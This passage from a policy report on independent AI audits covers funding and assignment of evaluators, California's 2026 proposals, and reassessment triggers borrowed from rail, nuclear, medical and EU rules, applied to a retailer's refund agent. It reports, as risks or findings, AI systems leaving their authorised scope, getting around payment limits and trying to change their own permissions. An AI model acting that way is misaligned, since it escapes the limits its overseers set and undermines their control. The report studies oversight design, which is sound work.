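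Access seems to matter to evaluators even more than money. The news site CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind California's new registry of evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in". She wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

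METR admits that a similar concern affected the wording of its report on OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions. Few assessors would disclose this much, and the disclosure gives readers more reason to trust the report. But METR had taken no payment, so refusing a developer's money does not remove the pressure.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators have proposed a partial remedy in their letter on standards. They want developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave editorial control with the evaluators. If three groups examine the same model, a lenient report will stand out beside two harsh ones, and the developer will find it harder to quietly exclude a single critic. Using three groups for one model would also take up more evaluators' time in a field that has only a few dozen groups.

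### Funds, lotteries and licences

Most proposals take either the choice of assessor or the payment away from the developer. They leave different problems unsolved:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer or the assessor's donors | A critic may not get another invitation |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers still control access |
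| Assignment by the state | Officials | Developers, ideally at a fixed fee | Few assessors to assign |
| Licensing | Developer, from a list | Developer | Shopping among licence holders |
| Overseer of auditors | Developer, from a list | Developer | The overseer may find failures too late |
| State assessor | Government | Taxpayers or industry fees | Staffing and political control |

Koivula and Tlaie give the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Siegel-Singh also favours pooling, with money from governments as well as companies, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

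If six companies each made the lowest contribution, they would provide $60 million a year, enough for 100 AAL-1 audits at $600,000 each. Finding assessors would then be harder than funding them. A greater difficulty is that contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could stop paying, or keep paying but give the next assessor four days instead of twenty. A compulsory levy and a legal right of access would prevent both, but they would require legislation.

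Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV associations as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first of these associations to inspect and insure boilers. Its members paid jointly for inspections, and because the association was also the insurer, it stood to lose money if an inspector overlooked a cracked boiler. By the time TÜV Rheinland certified the breast implant maker PIP, PIP was an ordinary client. The boiler owners' arrangement seems the better one to copy, although Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's largest risks could be harder to insure than a boiler because they might affect the whole world at once.

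Assignment by the state comes closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested. It would work less well with few assessors, mainly because the state could not easily get rid of a bad one. If only two organisations can properly test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, officials will hesitate to bar either, and both will know it. Assignments would also have to last longer than in Gujarat. An auditor can learn what matters about a textile factory in three days, whereas METR's team needed three visits to OpenAI to understand a single incident. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a long time.

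Licensing assessors probably works only if somebody regularly checks their work. Gujarat already had licensing when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so a dishonest auditor ran little risk.

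Brundage and colleagues would give this job to an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since 2002. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits are. An overseer could run re-checks like Gujarat's. With only a few audits each year, it would have to sample individual tests and interviews within each audit, since a random fifth of ten audits is only two.

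None of these arrangements would help if the worst developers didn't take part. A plant in Gujarat that failed to file an audit could lose its water and electricity, yet about three in ten plants in the sample filed nothing in a given year. Some said the rule didn't apply to them. The new arrangement made no significant difference to the number that filed, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants under the old arrangement didn't file.

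### The state as assessor

A government could do the assessments itself instead of hiring assessors. Civil servants have no clients to lose, can receive classified information and may have the power to demand evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, published the unflattering finding that GPT-6 Astra often left its authorised scope. It also documented harm that its own hacking tests had caused, which a firm with clients to reassure might have been slower to do.

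But AISI gets unreleased models through agreements with developers, so it too depends on their continued cooperation. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' goodwill for access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined.

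The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They can enter the control room unannounced, and the commission limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't become too friendly with its staff. The industry pays for almost the whole system through compulsory fees, but plant owners can't choose their inspectors, negotiate the price or withhold the money after a bad report. This suggests that the source of the money matters less than whether the payer can use it to pressure the assessor.

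The usual objection to government assessors is that governments generally pay much less than AI companies, and a regulator with too few experts ends up relying on the companies it regulates, as the FAA did with Boeing. Governments can fill some of the gap by hiring private evaluators. The AI Office already pays METR for technical help, and AISI is one of METR's donors. But METR still needs the developers' goodwill for much of its work, so governments that rely on it may face some of the pressure they hoped to avoid.

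Political control is a more serious weakness, because a government can put pressure on an assessor that answers to it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but the change removed a potential assessor of biased hiring software, for example. The NRC also came under political pressure, despite its long history. In May 2025, President Trump's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* required it to overhaul its rules and set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors. He dismissed one of its commissioners the following month.

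A government can also have a stake in the result. If ministers have promised that AI will bring growth, or a defence ministry wants to use a model, an unfavourable assessment is inconvenient for them too. In most countries, a small state institute may be most useful if it repeats a random part of the private assessors' work without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This takes fewer experts than assessing every model, and a minister who wanted a false result would have to influence two organisations instead of one.

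### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may be the first American state to try several of these remedies together. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the state's new laws on evaluators faster and to convene a group of experts. According to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he asked the experts about placing evaluators inside the leading companies, and whether independent verification organisations should verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

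The four experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom presented their 85-page report in Washington on 18 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says one of the report's aims is to make sure auditors assess risks accurately instead of putting on "regulatory theater".

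CalMatters lists three main proposals on auditor independence. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked enough independence or technical expertise. It would consider having officials assign assessments to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. And a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

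Other recommendations deal with what auditors could examine. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing would cover training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, which could help assessors a good deal because people inside Boeing, Cruise and OpenAI knew facts that an outsider would have taken weeks to find.

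The experts are firmest about licensing, although it did little in Gujarat without re-checks. They are most tentative about assignment, which the evidence supports better. The surcharge is a questionable way to raise money. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $60,000 to the price of a $600,000 audit, and a company free to choose the depth of its audit might buy a shallower one. The surcharge would do less harm if the state fixed both the fee and the depth.

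Evaluators based in the laboratories, which Newsom asked the experts to consider, would solve much of the access problem because they would see new models early and couldn't easily miss a change. But they would work alongside the people they assess, and Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If California adopts the idea, it could copy the nuclear regulators by choosing the evaluators itself and moving them to another company after a few years.

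The report covers only catastrophic risks, which California law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single event. The scheme would not cover the retailer's agent or discriminatory hiring software. The experts argue that a system of accredited auditors for catastrophic risks would make it easier to assess other harms later.

Much now depends on the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers, the parts of the plan voters are most likely to notice. Assigning auditors is less dramatic and would probably meet more resistance from companies that currently choose their own.

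## Which changes should require a new assessment

California could license auditors and assign them to AI companies, but auditors can examine only the changes referred to them. If every change needed an assessment, engineers would wait weeks to correct a spelling mistake, but a developer that chooses which changes count can decide that hardly any do. Regulators of railways, reactors, medical devices and weapons have each had to write a trigger, a rule for deciding whether a change is large enough to need a new assessment.

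### Six criteria on the railways

On EU railways, the company that wants to make a change classifies it first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) calls this company the "proposer". If the change affects safety, and the country has no rule of its own, the proposer's experts judge whether it is "significant" by six criteria:

- Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
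- Novelty: what is new to the railway industry, or just to this company.
- Complexity of the change.
- Monitoring: whether the company would be unable to watch the change in use and step in.
- Reversibility: whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system.
- Additionality: what the change amounts to when added to recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant.

For a significant change, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each is under control. It must also appoint an independent assessment body to examine how it carried out this work and what it found. For any other change, the regulation requires the proposer only to document why it classified the change as not significant. ERA, the EU's rail agency, points out that the proposer must still manage the risks under its own safety procedures.

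A change that requires a new assessment doesn't necessarily require an outside assessor. *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from SaRS, a British safety engineers' society, confirms that companies may use in-house assessment bodies. The proposer of the change also decides whether to act on the assessor's report, but must record its reasons if it disagrees.

The regulation gives the six criteria no scores or weights, so proposers have wide discretion in applying them. *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), a review for the rail agency, found that companies classed only 2% to 5% of changes as significant. It concluded that they were misusing the criteria to avoid the formal process and the independent assessor. They disliked the cost, and many feared that an assessor would expose internal problems, even though assessors must keep these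 confidential. Written justifications were usually poor or missing, and different people in the same company could classify the same change differently.

The low percentage doesn't prove much by itself, since most changes to a railway may well be minor. Only 38 of the 115 organisations the agency consulted replied, and about 20 of those were assessment bodies, which get more work when companies class more changes as significant. The missing justifications are harder to explain, because a company that had honestly found a change to be minor could have written down why.

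Jovicic also found that companies struggled most with operational and organisational changes. They called few changes significant, and most of those were technical. Companies may therefore struggle to judge changes in autonomy, because taking a clerk or a warehouse attendant out of the process is an operational change.

The Czech Rail Authority's *CSM (Common Safety Method)* explains that a company seeking authorisation for a rail vehicle must now always supply an independent assessment report, however it classified the change. This removes the incentive to call a change minor. The rule is workable for trains because they need authorisation far less often than most software needs an update.

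### The refund agent under the rail criteria

The railway criteria are easy to try on the retailer's agent, although no railway rule covers online shops. The table compares the original $100 limit with two later changes. In one, the supplier installs a new model and the limit stays at $100. In the other, the retailer raises the limit by $10 a month until it reaches $200.

| Criterion | First $100 limit | New model, same limit | Limit rises $10 a month |
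|---|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | Many wrong payments, none above $100 | Many wrong payments, none above $100 | Slightly larger wrong payments each month |
| Novelty | First time the agent pays without a clerk | New model doing a familiar job | Almost none |
| Complexity | Simple setting, complex model | High, since nobody can list what changed | Low |
| Monitoring | Weekly sample | Weekly sample | Weekly sample |
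| Reversibility | Easy, except for money already paid | Easy only while the supplier keeps the old model | Easy, except for money already paid |
| Additionality | No earlier changes | Earlier updates since the last assessment | Every rise since the last assessment |

The first change should count as significant, mainly because the retailer has no record of how the agent performs without clerks. A retailer that wanted to avoid an assessment could still correctly argue that it can watch the agent and reverse the setting in a minute. The regulation doesn't specify how to weigh these points against the agent's novelty. If the retailer classes the change as significant, an analyst from its finance department might be independent enough to assess it.

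The new model is harder to classify. It could make many more mistakes than the old one even if nobody changes a setting. The retailer can't know whether it does until somebody tests the model, so it needs some of the assessment's results to decide whether to have an assessment. Jovicic describes the same problem on the railways, where a company can't easily show that a safety-related change is minor without a proper risk assessment.

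The retailer may not know about the new model. Under the rail regulation, proposers are responsible for managing risks that their suppliers introduce, and may use contracts to require suppliers to take part in the process. The retailer's contract could also require notice of each new model and time to test it.

The monthly rises are small individually but add up to a large change. Assume that 100 requests a week fall into each $10 band between $100 and $200. The agent currently pays out about $240,000 a week by itself. The first rise adds about $10,500, or 4%, and none of the later ones adds much more than 5%. After ten months, the agent pays out $390,000 a week, 63% more than the assessor examined. The additionality criterion addresses this by requiring the retailer to compare a $200 limit with the assessed $100 limit rather than with last month's $190. Boeing expanded MCAS after first designing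 it, which shows how important it can be to return to the original assessment.

"Taking into account" earlier changes is still a matter of judgement, and a numerical threshold would be harder to avoid. The retailer could agree in advance to a new assessment whenever the agent's weekly payments have grown by 25% since the last assessment. Payments would reach that threshold at the fifth rise, when the limit is $150. A daily cap of $50,000 on total payments would also help, because the agent would reach it on an average day after the eighth rise, and someone would have to decide whether to lift it.

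The rail criteria don't apply when clerks gradually stop reading the proposals they approve, because the process begins when a company proposes a change and nobody proposed this one.

### Eight tests at a nuclear plant

US nuclear regulations give plant owners more specific questions. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations showing that it is safe. Section 50.59 of the regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), allows the owner to depart from that report without prior approval unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria.

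Four of the tests concern whether the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two concern whether it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The seventh covers the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the eighth covers departures from approved calculation methods.

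The owner applies the tests itself, as a railway company does. If a change meets any of them, the owner must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making it. Otherwise, the owner must write down why the change didn't need approval and send the commission a summary at least every 24 months. It must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the licence lasts.

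The safety report provides a fixed description to compare a change against. The regulation defines plant procedures to include the actions that the safety analysis assumes operators will take and how quickly they will act, so an owner who replaced an operator with software would be changing something the report describes. If the retailer had a report in which a clerk checks every refund, the first $100 limit would plainly contradict it. Most AI agents have no comparable document, so even an honest developer may struggle to say what has changed.

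The tests about new results would also be useful for AI. A new model might make fewer wrong refunds than the old one but occasionally reveal one customer's address to another. An average error rate would not show this problem, but the sixth test would catch it, however rare it was, if somebody recognized that it could happen.

The eight tests can miss gradual changes. The owner compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, and the tests don't require the owner to add up past increases. Ten minimal increases could each pass, as the retailer's monthly rises would if each counted as minimal.

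In July 2026 the commission proposed to loosen the rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that owners could use risk estimates, such as how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged, to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some calculation methods without approval if they followed a checking process that the commission had already approved. The commission says the wider proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Using risk estimates would probably make some classifications less subjective, but AI developers don't have a comparable measure of risk.

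In July, the commission's chairman said he hoped to have the final rule ready for review around the end of the year or early in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported in October that a different rule was the first major reactor reform completed under President Trump's 2025 order.

### Retesting after every change

The US military's rules for autonomous weapons set a lower threshold for retesting than for renewed approval. Under the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, senior defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change requires more testing to show that its safety features still work and that it still operates as intended. This includes regression testing, in which engineers rerun earlier tests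 to check whether the change has broken anything. Senior officials must review an approved weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

This seems better than a single trigger, because testing can be routine even when approval is rare. At the retailer, every new model would go through a standard set of tests, but the head of finance would see only the models that failed or came with wider permissions. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether a new model was significant.

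Functional safety engineers also start with a smaller check. Under IEC 61508, before modifying a system, they carry out an impact analysis to work out which safety functions the change could affect. They then return to the earliest stage of the work that the change affects. For software, the 2010 edition highly recommends rechecking the changed module at every safety integrity level (SIL). From SIL 2 it also highly recommends rechecking other affected modules, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 revalidating the complete system.

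A change in how people use the equipment can also require a new assessment. If the retailer removed the attendant who watches its driverless trucks, the engineers would have to revisit the hazard analysis, even though the scanner's software is unchanged.

Impact analysis saves work when engineers can show that a change leaves most of the program unaffected. They can often show this for a shutdown controller, but it is much harder for a retrained AI model, because training can alter its behaviour on any request, including those they did not mean to affect. Engineers analysing such a model would usually have to conclude that everything needs retesting. A change to the refund limit is easier to analyse because they can see exactly which requests it affects.

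### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have tried to avoid repeated reviews of software that makers expect to improve. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under the agency's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the changes the maker expects, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

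For example, a company might sell software that looks for tumours in adults' chest scans. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software every three months, provided it tests each version on 2,000 new scans and releases only versions that find at least 95% of the tumours. The FDA would review this plan once. If the company later wanted to sell the software for scans of children, which the plan doesn't cover, it would have to apply again.

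A similar plan would suit the retailer. An assessor could approve increases in the refund limit up to $200, provided that for each increase a random sample of 400 refunds contains no more than eight errors. New models would need to pass the same check. Handling refunds for outside sellers would require a new assessment. One assessment could then cover a year of ordinary changes.

The plan depends on the quality of its tests, which the developer usually runs. A test of refund accuracy wouldn't reveal that a new model had learned to get around the payment limit. The plan should therefore state what would suspend it, such as any attempt by the agent to change its own permissions, although the people who write it can list only the dangers they have thought of.

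EU medicines law grades changes by their likely effect. The EU regulation on changes to authorised medicines (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines a minor "type IA" change as one with minimal or no impact on quality, safety or efficacy, and a major "type II" change as one that may have a significant impact. A company can make a type IA change first and notify the regulator afterwards, but it needs approval before making most type II changes. An AI developer could similarly send its assessor a monthly list of small fixes, so that the assessor would at least see the changes the developer had called minor.

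### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" after going on sale. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

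The last exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the FDA has to approve those plans, while a provider using the AI Act's internal-control route both writes and judges its own. The provider also makes the first decision about whether a later change is substantial. Even if it decides that the change is substantial, the new assessment will usually be internal too.

The definition could still cover some changes in autonomy. Suppose an employer uses software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter confirms each rejection. The employer then lets the software reject people by itself. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the change may affect compliance. If it is a substantial modification, the employer takes on the legal duties of a provider. But if the original provider had planned for automatic rejection in its assessment, nobody would need to assess the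 system again. These rules would apply to the retailer's agent only if it counted as high-risk.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but letting an agent act without approval requires no training, so that change doesn't count toward the threshold.

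### Assessments that lapse

All these rules depend on someone noticing a change and classifying it correctly. Brundage and colleagues would also have an auditor's conclusion lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes require another evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it.

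Under a lapsing certificate, a company that changes the model and does nothing else loses its certificate, provided the auditor can detect the change, whereas the rail rule lets a company carry on as before if it never classifies a change as significant.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's governance, safety culture and incident response every six or twelve months. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews. Automated monitoring would track the fastest-changing things, including settings, the model's behaviour and how people use it.

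Monitoring how people use the system could detect clerks who have stopped reading the proposals. The retailer could mix 50 deliberately wrong proposals into each week's work and count how many the clerks reject, much as Anthropic tested whether programmers noticed a dangerous command. The certificate could require them to reject at least 40. If the number fell to 15, the certificate would lapse even though the software, permissions and written procedure had not changed.

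Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on how large a change, in capability for example, should require recertification. They also warn auditors against overreacting to small changes. In their grading of audits, certificates downgrade automatically only from AAL-3, which wasn't yet feasible when the paper came out. At AAL-1, the auditor's conclusions become outdated quickly, and a customer may have no way of knowing when.

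If these regimes applied to the retailer's agent, they would treat the retailer's changes in different ways. The table assumes that the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

| Regime | Who classifies first | First $100 limit | New model, same limit | Limit rises $10 a month | Clerks stop reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rail | Company making the change | Probably caught | Depends on the company's judgement | Caught when the rises add up | Missed |
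| US nuclear | Plant owner | Caught if risk rises more than minimally | Caught if risk rises more than minimally | May pass one at a time | Missed |
| US weapons and IEC 61508 | Engineers, who test first | Caught | Caught | Caught, but needs little retesting | Missed |
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer, under an approved plan | Caught unless planned | Caught if it fails the planned tests | Caught above the planned ceiling | Missed unless the plan monitors clerks |
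| EU AI Act | Provider | Caught if unplanned and compliance suffers | Caught if unplanned and compliance suffers | Caught if unplanned and compliance suffers | Probably missed |
| Lapsing certificate | Auditor, through conditions set in advance | Caught | Caught | Caught when it passes the stated limit | Caught if someone monitors clerks |

### Software that changes every week

A trigger for reassessment that works for six updates a year may fail for 52. If a supplier releases a new version every week and each outside review takes 20 working days, four reviews would be under way at any time, and every version would reach customers a month late. At the AAL-1 price of $300,000 to $600,000, the reviews would cost between $15.6 million and $31.2 million a year. A certificate tied to one exact version would be no better, because that version would be out of date before the auditor finished.

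If only 2% to 5% of the updates needed a full review, as on the railways, the supplier would need one to three reviews a year, which a company with thousands of business customers could afford. But choosing the right updates to review is difficult when the supplier saves as much as $600,000 each time it calls an update minor.

Delay can also make customers less safe. If fraudsters find a sentence that gets the agent to pay, and this costs the retailer $12,000 a week, a four-week review of the fix costs another $48,000. Developers should therefore release urgent repairs first and have them assessed afterwards. They might call too many updates urgent, so this exception should not cover anything that widens an agent's permissions. Lowering the refund limit or giving work back to the clerks should never have to wait for an assessor.

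Automatic tests can screen ordinary updates, but a poorly chosen pass mark can cause many false alarms. Suppose the retailer checks a fresh sample of 400 refunds for each weekly version and calls in an assessor if it finds more than eight errors. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would fail by chance about once a year. One that gets 2% wrong would fail about 21 times a year, even though it makes only 160 mistakes a week and the retailer has promised to stay below 300. Checking 1,600 refunds and allowing 46 errors would cut these false alarms to less than one a year, but would take four times the work.

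Someone independent also has to check the updates that a supplier classes as minor, since these never reach an assessor. If a supplier classes 50 updates as minor in a year and five of them are not, an assessor who picks ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. The supplier wouldn't know in advance which ten would be picked, so it would have a reason to classify every update honestly. This is the same idea as the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, and it would cost far less than reviewing every release.
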